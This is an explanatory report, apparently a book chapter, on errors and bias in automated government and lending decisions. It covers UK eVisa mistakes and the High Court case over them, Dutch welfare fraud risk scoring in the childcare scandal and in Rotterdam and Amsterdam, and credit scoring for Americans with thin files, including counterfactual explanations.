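The Home Office has another form for people who have lost access to work, benefits or services because it gave a bank or another government department the wrong status. People without an eVisa, who cannot look up their own record, can also use it. Applicants can attach decision letters and other evidence, and should get an answer within seven working days. The mistake in Suarez's case was visible on the eVisa itself, so it belonged on the error form instead. Neither form provides temporary proof of status to show an employer.

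Corrections also depend on Home Office staff being able to make them. In Helios, a separate border system, staff could not amend wrong records themselves and had no dedicated way to report them, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

### What 64,778 corrections mean

For a long time the Home Office refused to say how many errors people had reported. Lord Hanson, a minister, said collecting the figures would have cost too much, but the department later published them. They show it corrected 64,778 errors reported through the online form between September 2025 and May 2026. The monthly total ranged from 5,390 to 8,198.

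Dividing 64,778 by 10 million gives about 0.65%, but this is not the share of eVisas that are wrong, because the count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, that people reported in some other way or that the Home Office had not yet fixed. It could also count the same person twice. Many of the 10 million people may not have needed their eVisa during those nine months, so had no reason to check it. To measure the error rate, the Home Office could take a random sample of eVisas and compare them with the decisions they are supposed to show.

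The time that each error lasts matters as well. If errors arise at a steady rate,

number wrong at any moment = new errors per month × average months until correction.

The Home Office corrected about 7,200 errors a month, but the published totals don't show how long the errors lasted. If each had lasted a week, about 1,700 people whose records were later corrected would have had a wrong record at any one time. If each had lasted six months, as BSC's did, the number would be about 43,000.

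According to evidence in the High Court, the public sent 116,011 enquiries about eVisas from April to October 2025. Of these, 81,461 involved errors that the Home Office had to deal with, and the other 34,550 involved no error. Enquiries involving errors averaged about 11,600 a month, well above the number of corrections, although the two figures cover different periods and it is unclear which channels the enquiries came through.

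The3million's own estimate is far higher, at nearly 940,000 people. The group had received 1,877 reports of problems and assumed these were 0.2% of the total. It based this on two mass errors for which the Home Office had released figures. Of the 52,000 people affected, 36 had reported a problem to the3million, or about 0.07%, so 0.2% was meant to be cautious. But many people affected by a mass error may never have noticed it, whereas someone who has just lost a job offer has a strong reason to complain. The group may therefore hear about a larger share of serious problems than it assumed, in which case 940,000 is too high an estimate of the number of people who had them.

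### The High Court refuses to require a backup

Suarez and BSC continued their case after the Home Office corrected their eVisas. They wanted the department to offer another proof of status in exceptional cases, either on paper or in another electronic form. A second document copied from the same faulty record would have repeated the mistake, but a letter from an official who had checked the facts could have helped them both.

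Their first argument was that the Home Secretary had fettered her discretion. A minister may have a policy about how she will normally use a discretionary power, but she must remain willing to consider exceptions. If she rules them out, she fetters her discretion. Capsticks' *Discretion restated* describes a case in which the Home Office would not consider using its discretion because an applicant had failed to meet a mandatory requirement. The High Court held that this was unlawful fettering.

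The regulations allow the Home Secretary to issue proof of status as a physical or an electronic document. The claimants argued that by always choosing the electronic one, whatever happened to the person, she had closed her mind to exceptions. Mr Justice Eyre rejected this in the Administrative Court on 30 March 2026, in *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD*. He held that the discretion she had to exercise was whether to issue a document at all, and that she still considered this for each eligible applicant. Her general choice of eVisas was one way of using her power to choose the format, rather than a refusal to use it.

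The remaining argument was that the choice was irrational. The claimants said that any digital system will sometimes fail, that failures cause serious hardship, and that a backup in exceptional cases would reduce that hardship. The Home Office accepted that people could suffer through no fault of their own, but said the claimants had overstated how often this happened. It pointed to its arrangements for reporting and fixing errors, and had a 12-month plan to stabilise the system.

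Eyre accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether a backup was needed, so he could not say that every reasonable minister would provide one. He thought that weighing the general benefits of a fully digital system against the hardship it caused some individuals was mainly a political judgement. Danielle Johnson had won her irrationality case over Universal Credit partly because the government conceded that the effect on her served no policy, whereas here the Home Office was defending the policy itself.

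Lawyers were considering an appeal after the ruling, Computer Weekly reported. Eyre also confirmed that people can still go to court to have their own eVisas fixed, especially in urgent cases. Courts can do more than correct a record, as in a case described in No5 Chambers' *Court quashes refusal of authority to carry notice* (2025), where the judge ordered the Home Office to make sure that a man who had lived in Britain for 32 years could return.

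## Fraud risk scores in Dutch welfare

Unlike people with a wrong eVisa, who can see what it says, Dutch benefit recipients usually could not tell that software had scored them as likely to break the rules. The score helped decide whose file an official would open, but it did not take away anyone's benefits by itself. What happened next depended on what the official found and how the law treated it.

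### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of a nursery or childminder. They pay the rest, called their own contribution. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends.

In 2018 it emerged that the Dutch tax authority had for years wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters. It chose whom to investigate partly by using a machine-learning model that scored claims for risk. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using income and whether a parent was a Dutch national, but that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. Officials also selected parents in other ways, such as investigating every customer of a childcare agency they suspected.

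The debts came from a strict reading of the law. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full contribution, the authority treated her as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €20,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it. She receives €18,000 and should pay the other €2,000 herself, but she can prove only €1,500 of her share. Her proven costs are therefore €19,500, and 90% of that is €17,550. These figures are invented.

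| | Benefit in proportion to proven costs | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| Benefit due | €17,550 | €0 |
| Debt for one year | €450 | €18,000 |
| Debt for three such years | €1,350 | €54,000 |

A perfectly accurate risk model would not have protected this mother. Her paperwork really was €500 short, so an official who examined it would have found a fault. The model mattered because it affected who ran the risk of such a debt. For a parent with this fault,

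expected debt = chance of examination × chance that the official finds the fault × amount reclaimed.

If officials always find the fault, a parent with a 2% chance of examination has an expected debt of €360 under the strict reading, and one with a 6% chance has €1,080. Under a reading proportional to proven costs, the expected debts would be €9 and €27. Biased selection would still be unfair, but the debts would be too small to ruin anyone.

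Officials' methods added to the harm. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists the signs reviewers now look for when deciding whether officials treated a parent with prejudice. These signs include stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents, failing to ask for missing ones, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

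### The missing hardship clause

The law on these benefits had no general hardship clause, which would have let officials set a rule aside when its effect was disproportionate. With one, an official could have accepted that €500 was unproven and still reclaimed only €450, or nothing if the mother had lost a receipt.

Parents who went to court usually lost. For years the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, held that the law required the authority to reclaim the full benefit. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved. Unlike the British judges in Danielle Johnson's case, the Dutch judges concluded that the existing law allowed an adjustment, but by then many families had spent years repaying.

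Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and later that year the Council of State apologised for keeping to the strict approach for too long.

A hardship clause works only if an official learns of the hardship, so it would have done little for a parent whose benefit stopped without anyone looking at her case.

### Compensation at the end of 2026

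Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Nearly all of these victims had received at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The compensation formula includes 25% of the amount a parent wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. For the invented mother with €54,000 of debts and ten years of trouble, those two parts would be €13,500 and €10,000.

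About a third of the recognised parents, some 14,740, had not passed a quick first check of the records. Staff recognised them only after a full review, in which they looked at each year in more detail and listened to the parent's own account.

The government may also have paid people who were not victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper NRC put their number at 20,000 or more, based on seven sources and internal documents. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, called this account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute is about parents whose benefit the authority had stopped because they supposedly never answered its letters. Palmen argued in a letter to parliament that postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied.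 Settling the number would mean reviewing every parent again, which she refuses to do because it would alarm families who were promised they could keep the money.

Parents who lost more than the standard award covers, such as a house or a business, can claim compensation for the additional damage. About 16,000 are still waiting for a decision, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen* (2026), the Council of State's summary of two rulings of 2 December. The court gives the benefits agency two weeks to decide a late claim because the law sets that period, but admits that this is unrealistic. An agency normally pays a penalty for missing such a deadline, but the court has set the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027 because fines were not speeding up decisions. It acknowledges that this is in tension with parents' right to effective legal protection.

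The government wants to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. The foundation handling most of the additional claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion. The standard awards account for less than €2 billion of that.

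The courts are still working out who was harmed. In November 2026, a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had also acted unlawfully towards one victim's children, because it could have foreseen that years of debt collection would hurt them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*).

### Rotterdam's ranking

Nobody outside the government has published a full test of the childcare model. Rotterdam's model for basic welfare payments, which some 30,000 residents receive, is much better understood. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years asking the city for it. The city handed over the code and the finished model but withheld the training data for privacy reasons, then accidentally disclosed the data in a file of charts.

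Rotterdam had used the model since 2017, with help from the consulting firm Accenture. It processed 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, languages and mental health history. Some were caseworkers' opinions, such as comments on a person's appearance. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city ranked everyone by score. People in the top tenth could be referred for investigation, and the city picked about 1,000 people a year on average.

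A high rank could lead to a request for bank statements, or to a home visit in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there. The rank itself did not reduce anyone's benefit. An investigator who found nothing wrong had no reason to stop the payments, but small mistakes led to cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the end of the benefit.

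### How trees score an unfamiliar person

The model was built from decision trees. A tree asks a short series of questions about a person, at most nine in Rotterdam's case, and each answer leads to another question or to an endpoint called a leaf. Every leaf holds a number, which the training software worked out from past cases. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, and the software built each one to correct the errors left by those before it. The model adds up the numbers from the 500 leaves a person reaches and converts the total, *s*, into a score. A common formula for this is

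score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 0.8 gives about 0.69.

A hypothetical recipient is a 24-year-old widower with two children and fluent Dutch. One tree sorts people by whether they are under 30, have children and have had money problems. All three are true of him, so he lands in a leaf with 30 past cases, nearly all of them mothers aged 28 or 29. Investigators found a breach of the rules in 21 of the 30, so the leaf raises his score. The tree doesn't check whether he is a widower, and the city can't see from the leaf that it has hardly any past cases like his. The other 499 trees work the same way. If his total across the trees is 0.8, it converts to a score of 0.69, the same score that someone who resembles thousands of past cases would get from that total.

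Such a model routinely scores people whose combination of facts did not appear in its training data. Even if all 315 facts were yes-or-no answers, there would be about 10⁹⁵ possible combinations, and the training data covered roughly 12,700 people. The method relies on partial resemblance, which works when the data includes many young people, many fathers and so on, even if it includes no young fathers.

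People under 27 made up nearly 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have contained about 880 of them, but the city's training data had 52. If a fifth of those were parents, the model had about ten young parents to learn from. Yet age influenced the score almost three times as much as the next most important factor, and being young raised the score. Lenders have a similar difficulty with applicants who have barely borrowed before.

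Gaps in the records also affected the scores. Rotterdam stored each person's language as a code, and many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. The model gave these people high scores more often than it did other people. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a caseworker's comment in fields such as "attitude". For one profile that the journalists tested, the missing comment slightly raised the score.

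### Learning from people who were already suspects

Only an investigation could mark a past case as "fraud" or "no fraud", so the training data contained only people the city had investigated. The city had picked some of them at random. Others came from anonymous tips, the model itself, or themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those picked at random. The model therefore learned from a group very different from the people it would score.

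This can make a pattern appear where none exists. Braun and colleagues imagine a case where tips uncover more fraud than other methods and more often concern women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of men and 20% of women break a rule.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| How the city chose them | At random | From tips |
| Investigated | 200 | 100 |
| Found to have broken a rule | 40 | 60 |
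| Rate in the training data | 20% | 60% |

The software would estimate that women are three times as likely as men to break the rules, and would flag more women for investigation. If investigators checked another 400 women who had broken the rules at the ordinary rate, they would find 80 more breaches, and the rate for women in the data would fall to 140 out of 500, or 28%. Recording the innocent results therefore corrects some of the error, but not all of it, because new tips arrive every year. A city that recorded only the breaches would see 80 new offenders, all women, and conclude that the model had been right.

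Random checks are the best protection, since they show how common breaches are in each group, whatever the model predicts. But at Rotterdam's breach rate, nearly four out of five people checked would have done nothing wrong.

The label "fraud" was also broad enough that someone who forgot a form could be put in the same category as someone who hid a job. Welfare recipients must report changes in their income or household, and Rotterdam said it wanted to find unreported changes quickly so that nobody received too much or too little for long.

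### The journalists' tests

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this means it found breaches at 1.5 times the 21% rate for random selection, then about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule and 68 would not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the gain was small for such an intrusive system.

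To see what drove the scores, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data. They listed everyone as a woman in one copy and as a man in the other, and left the other facts unchanged. They then ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. They did the same with other characteristics and with whole profiles.

| Everyone in the data becomes | Compared with | Times as likely to be flagged |
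|---|---|---|
| A woman | A man | 1.25 |
| Someone who has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Someone who passed it 720 days ago | More than 1.5 |
| Someone with poor Dutch on all measures | Someone with good Dutch | 2.22 |
| A mother with money problems | A man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
| A migrant mother | A single Dutch man | More than 5 |

Copying the data in this way separates a trait from whatever usually accompanies it. In the real data, parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall. When the researchers gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the ratio was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts about parents' lives, such as having been in a relationship.

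The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. Their tests show what affected the model's scores, but not how often it was wrong about each group. Some of the profiles they created were also improbable, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and the model scored them like any others.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's selection of facts four times before suspending it in 2021. According to WIRED, which investigated the system with Lighthouse, government-backed auditors had found by then that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city's code contained a test for bias against particular groups, but the city told the journalists it had never run the test. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes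 argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that nobody needed to wait for test results, because reading the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare would have revealed the bias before the city used the model.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew what had gone wrong elsewhere and thought it could do better. According to the newspaper Trouw, it wanted a more efficient welfare system without secrecy or a hunt for supposed fraudsters. The city had a reasonable case for trying, because officials already chose which applications to investigate and their judgement could be biased too. A model's choices are at least easier to test, since the city can run the same application through it twice with one fact changed.

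The city's tool, Smart Check, examined new applications, whereas Rotterdam had ranked people already on welfare. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, Smart Check used municipal data such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. A high score marked an application as worth investigating. Staff still decided whether to refuse it, but an investigation could delay payment and might lead to a refusal.

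Amsterdam assessed the tool's effects on privacy and human rights, as the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* records. It used only 15 facts and left out sex, age and nationality. It also chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which works out a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up:

s = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Staff could see how much each fact had added to a score. If a woman had lived at six addresses in two years, they could see that this had raised her score. The formula could not account for why she had moved, for example to escape a violent partner, unless one of the other 14 facts happened to reflect it, but an official who read the explanation could ask her the reason.

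Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias. In tests on past cases, the model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, because the remaining facts still carried traces of where people came from. The city responded by reweighting the training data. Instead of minimising the plain average error, the software minimised

(1/n) Σ wᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where wᵢ is larger for the cases that should count for more. This narrowed the gap on past cases. But the weights correct the pattern in one set of data, and new applicants may not follow it.

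Critics doubted that any such correction would be enough. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was shocked to hear in February 2023 that it planned to score every welfare application, according to Braun, Geiger and Guo in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*. Human rights groups object to such predictive systems because people can be investigated without having done anything suspicious and cannot get a meaningful explanation. European law restricts some fully automated decisions, but here an official still decided about the benefit. The Max Planck Society describes a study of benefit recipients in which offering a right to appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI decisions and did not change their basic opposition.

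In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. The city could have adjusted the weights again, but it could not be sure the new weights would work for the next group of applicants. It had promised that the model would be both fairer and more effective than its staff, and it withdrew Smart Check because the model met neither goal.

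## Credit for people with little or no credit history

Rotterdam's model scored every welfare recipient, however unusual, but American credit scores usually require a minimum amount of information. If an applicant has borrowed too little, the scoring software returns no score, and most lenders will refuse the loan. People who only just meet the minimum have what lenders call a thin file. They may get a score, but it predicts their behaviour less well than other people's scores do.

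### How a credit score is learned

Credit bureaus are companies that collect lenders' reports on who has borrowed, how much they owe and whether they pay on time. To build a score, a developer takes a large set of old files and checks which of those people later fell seriously behind on a debt, typically by 90 days within two years. A formula learned from these files estimates a new applicant's probability of default, *p*, which the developer converts into points:

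score = a + b × ln((1 − p) / p).

The constants a and b put the result on a convenient scale, and a lower risk gives a higher score.

The best-known American credit score is FICO's. According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), payment history makes up 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. All five depend on having borrowed, and FICO calculates a score only if the person has an account at least six months old and a lender has reported on an account within the past six months.

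People can fail to meet these conditions without ever having missed a payment. A young adult may not have had time to meet them. A recent immigrant may have repaid loans for decades in another country, but her American credit file starts empty. Someone who pays for everything in cash gives lenders nothing to report. A widow may have managed the household's mortgage and credit cards for thirty years while every account was in her husband's name.

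### 32 million adults without a score

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US consumer finance regulator, published its latest count of adults without credit scores in June 2025. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, found that 7.0 million adults had no credit record in December 2020. About 25 million more had a record that was too old or contained too little information for scoring software to use. Together, the two groups made up about one in eight adults.

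The count is for 2020 partly because the researchers needed later data to make it. Credit bureaus hold fragments of files that they have not yet matched to anyone's main record. The researchers identified likely fragments by looking for records that disappeared within four years, which required data from December 2024.

They also corrected the regulator's widely cited estimate for 2010. The original data left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the regulator counted many of them as having no record.

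| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* reported the correction, but its headline is true only of people with no credit record. The correction lowered the share of adults without a score, which is what matters to most lenders, only from 19.3% to about 18.5%. It mainly moved people from the "no record" category to the "record but no score" category. The actual improvement came between 2010 and 2020, when the share of adults with a score rose by almost six percentage points.

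### How thin data pull a person towards the average

A lender that knows little about an applicant has to rely more on what it knows about applicants in general. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, use a standard statistical formula for this. In simplified form,

estimated risk = w × risk suggested by the person's record + (1 − w) × average risk.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the record is:

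w = V / (V + N),

where V measures how much true risk varies between applicants and N measures the noise in the record, meaning the random error in what it suggests about someone's risk. As the noise grows, the weight on the person's own record shrinks.

In a hypothetical example, a borrower's record suggests a 4% risk of default, the average risk is 15%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%.

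| | Long record | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on her own record | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Contribution of her record | 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% | 0.3 × 4% = 1.2% |
| Contribution of the average | 0.1 × 15% = 1.5% | 0.7 × 15% = 10.5% |
| **Estimated risk** | **5.1%** | **11.7%** |
| Decision | Approved | Refused |

She needs a weight of at least 0.45 to get the loan. Blattner and Nelson apply the formula to the logarithm of the odds of default rather than to percentages. Doing that here would give estimates of 4.6% and 10.3% and lead to the same two decisions.

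If the lender's figures are right, 11.7% of people with a thin file like hers would default, and the lender cannot tell which ones, so the refusal is not a miscalculation. In Cen and Raghavan's terms, this uncertainty is epistemic, because more information about her would reduce it.

The same pull can help a risky borrower. Suppose the average risk were 8% and a borrower's record suggested 14%. With a long record, the lender would estimate the risk at 13.4% and refuse the loan, but with a thin file it would estimate 9.8% and approve it. Noise therefore most harms reliable borrowers whom the lender groups with riskier people.

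### Blattner and Nelson's study of mortgage applicants

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson wanted to know whether credit scores are less accurate for some groups and, if so, whether the cause is the formula or the data. They linked anonymised credit records for 50 million Americans, covering 2009 to 2017, with property records, information on mortgage lenders and a marketing database. They estimated people's race or ethnicity from names and addresses, and used a credit bureau's estimates of income.

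A lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid the mortgage. The researchers therefore looked at how refused applicants handled their other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the next two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one such debt. Among people who got a mortgage, falling behind on other debts was closely related to falling behind on the mortgage.

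They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen person who defaulted. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

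Thin files were a large part of the reason. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, which means the score put 28 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order for the first group and 15 for the second. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem with better algorithms. They trained several models on about 365,000 applicants, including a conventional statistical formula and a boosted-tree model of the same general kind as Rotterdam's. They also gave each group its own model and reweighted the training data, as Amsterdam did. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much.

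Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Disadvantaged applicants had fewer accounts, shorter histories, fewer types of loan and more past defaults, all of which made the score less accurate. Most of the other half came from people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people with less stable incomes. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, did not help.

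To estimate how better data would change approvals, they needed to know how risky people were at the edge of being refused. American regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans at such a time and sees three extra defaults, the borrowers at the edge have a default rate of about 30%. (The actual rates were between 6% and 7% for both minority and non-minority borrowers.)

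They used this information to simulate the mortgage market. The random error in minority applicants' credit scores was typically about 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Removing that difference raised minority applicants' approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted.

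For low-income applicants, equally accurate scores raised approvals by only 0.8 points. One reason is that the better scores also showed that some borrowers lenders had been approving were risky.

The 8 points are an estimate of the effect equally accurate scores would have, and nobody has yet found the data needed to produce such scores. The study also covers mortgage applicants, most of whom had borrowed before, so it provides little evidence about people with no credit file.

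Other research has found more benefit from algorithms. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) describes a study by Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy in which machine learning applied to ordinary credit records produced more favourable risk estimates for young and low-income borrowers. A 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's own paper found that machine learning modestly improved accuracy and approvals but did not close the gaps between groups. Better models can therefore help people with thin files even if their scores remain less accurate than everyone else's.

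Blattner and Nelson also warn that the problem can perpetuate itself, since someone who is refused credit because of a thin file loses the chance to add to it.

### What a second record can do

A lender can look for information elsewhere, which will help some applicants and hurt others. Suppose it obtains a second record for the woman with the thin file, as noisy as the first but with unrelated errors. If this record also indicates a 4% risk, her estimated risk falls from 11.7% to 9.9%, and she gets the loan. If it indicates 20%, her estimated risk rises to 13.6%.

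Bank accounts are the most promising source of data on people with little or no credit history. The Federal Reserve compares overdrafts to missed payments, regular deposits and balances to amounts owed, and the age of a bank account to the length of a credit history. In an October 2025 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said such data could give a "second look" to people whose credit scores would not qualify them.

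Zhao and Cochran tested this for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They combined credit records with bank-account data for people who had opened new credit accounts in 2018 and 2019, and checked who repaid over the next twelve months. They compared logistic regression, a conventional statistical method, with machine learning, each with and without the bank data. The table shows the share of people a cautious lender would approve if it refused anyone with a predicted risk above 3%.

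| Group | Conventional, credit data | Conventional, plus bank data | Machine learning, credit data | Machine learning, plus bank data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65.2% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Lower income | 40.3% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Higher income | 69.9% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| Recent serious payment problems | 8.5% | 9.6% | 13.1% | 15.0% |

People with recent payment problems gained, perhaps because their bank accounts showed that some had recovered. People on lower incomes lost approvals when the lender added bank data to either method, while those on higher incomes gained.

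Zhao and Cochran point out that using bank data reduced lending to lower-income people who went on to default, which can spare them debts they cannot repay. But it also reduced lending to people who would have repaid. With the conventional method, approvals fell by 1.8 percentage points among all lower-income people and by only 1.1 points among those who defaulted, so they must have fallen by slightly more than 1.8 points among those who repaid.

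In this test the better algorithm raised overall approvals by 2.5 points, while bank data raised them by only 0.5. These figures cover everyone, whereas Blattner and Nelson asked what would close the gap between groups, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Zhao and Cochran's data also contained few people with little or no credit history, for whom a second record should matter most. They expect bank data would have done better with more such people, but they could not test this.

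They also estimate that lenders could use bank data to score between 18 and 40 million adults who lack robust credit histories. They assumed that 50 million adults have no score, based on the uncorrected figures for 2010. Applying their other assumptions to the newer figure of 32 million gives roughly 16 to 26 million. The rest would mostly be people without a bank account, including many who use cash.

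Lenders have begun to act on this idea. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the checkout, has a new model that approves some people its older models declined, including some with no FICO score. Whether these borrowers can afford the loans will become clear only as repayments come due. The Federal Reserve cautions that many models using alternative data have not yet been through a full economic cycle, so their performance in a recession is uncertain. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (October 2026) still described many lenders as "exploring" such data.

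### Rent, foreign records and human judgement

Rent is often a household's largest regular payment, and a lender can find it in bank statements or reports from landlords. Rent records could help a young tenant or a widow who has always paid on time. They would not help someone who pays cash to a landlord who keeps no usable records, and they could harm a tenant who has fallen behind. The Federal Reserve lists rent among the useful sources but does not estimate how much it would help on its own.

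Foreign credit records would address the immigrant's problem more directly, since they contain the history that her American file lacks. The lender would have to confirm that the foreign file is hers and work out whether a late payment there means the same as one in the United States. Foreign records would not help immigrants from countries without good credit records. Zhao and Cochran's test did not include foreign records, so it did not measure how well they predict repayment in America.

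A loan officer could consider all of this evidence by hand, which is called manual underwriting. Lenders have long done this for mortgages and business loans, where the income from the loan can cover the cost. But according to the Federal Reserve, a $500 loan repaid in three instalments at an annual rate of 36% brings in only $30.30. An hour of an officer's time could easily cost more than that, even before counting losses from unpaid loans. People with unusual histories who want small loans will therefore usually depend on software.

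Blattner and Nelson's simulation suggests that looking beyond the credit score is worthwhile for mortgages. When they removed all other information, such as the applicant's debts relative to income and anything the lender had learned from dealing with her, the gap in mistaken refusals between disadvantaged applicants and others grew. This supports manual underwriting only indirectly, because software can use some of that information too.

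### What an American refusal notice must contain

When an American lender refuses someone credit, it must send an adverse-action notice giving the "principal reasons". The requirement dates from 1976 and supports the law against discrimination in lending. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how official guidance applies this requirement to credit scoring. The reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

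In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms must meet the same standard. This is harder with a model that combines hundreds of facts, because the effect of one fact may depend on several others, and regulators do not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. (In the European Union the score itself can count as an automated decision, as the Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA ruling.)

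A notice might truthfully give "short credit history" and "high use of available credit" as reasons. The applicant would learn what counted against her, but not how long a history she needs or how much of her card balance to pay off. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary homeowner, Mario, who is refused a renovation loan and wants to know both why he was refused and how to improve his chances next time. Researchers call the second problem algorithmic recourse.

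### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed looking for the version of a person's data that is as close as possible to the real one but produces a different result. For a loan, the software solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ T,

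where x is the applicant's data, x′ is a changed version of it, f is the scoring formula, T is the pass mark and d measures the size of the change.

An invented engineer moved from India to the United States 20 months ago. She opened a credit card straight away and now uses 60% of its limit. The lender's formula is

f = 600 + months of credit history − 2 × percentage of card limit used,

and the pass mark is 560. Her score is 600 + 20 − 120 = 500, so she needs another 60 points. Suppose the lender counts a change of one year in her history, or of ten percentage points in her card use, as one unit:

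d = change in months / 12 + change in percentage points / 10.

She could reach 560 with 60 more months of history, a change of 5 units, or by cutting her card use to 30% of her limit, a change of 3 units. Combinations of the two fall in between. The smallest change is the cut in card use, so the software's explanation is that she would have qualified if she had been using 30% of her limit.

This is more useful than the notice because it gives her a target. But the software's answer depends on the units. If the lender had counted two years of history as one unit, the longer history would have been a change of only 2.5 units, and the software would have advised her to wait five years.

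Each change should be measured by how hard it is for the applicant to make. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that a lender doesn't know this in advance, since one applicant may find it easier to save money and another to get a job. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that the search should therefore begin with what the particular applicant can change. If the engineer needs the loan now, this would rule out building a longer credit history.

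Changes that are possible separately may also be impossible together. In one example from the 2018 paper, an applicant is told to reduce her debt by $5,000 and increase her savings by 50%, but she might have to spend her savings to pay off the debt. The software can offer several explanations to choose from, but *PermuteAttack* (2020), which applies the method to credit scoring, notes that these can contradict each other. One may recommend changing a fact that another leaves unchanged.

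### When the decisive fact is not in the data

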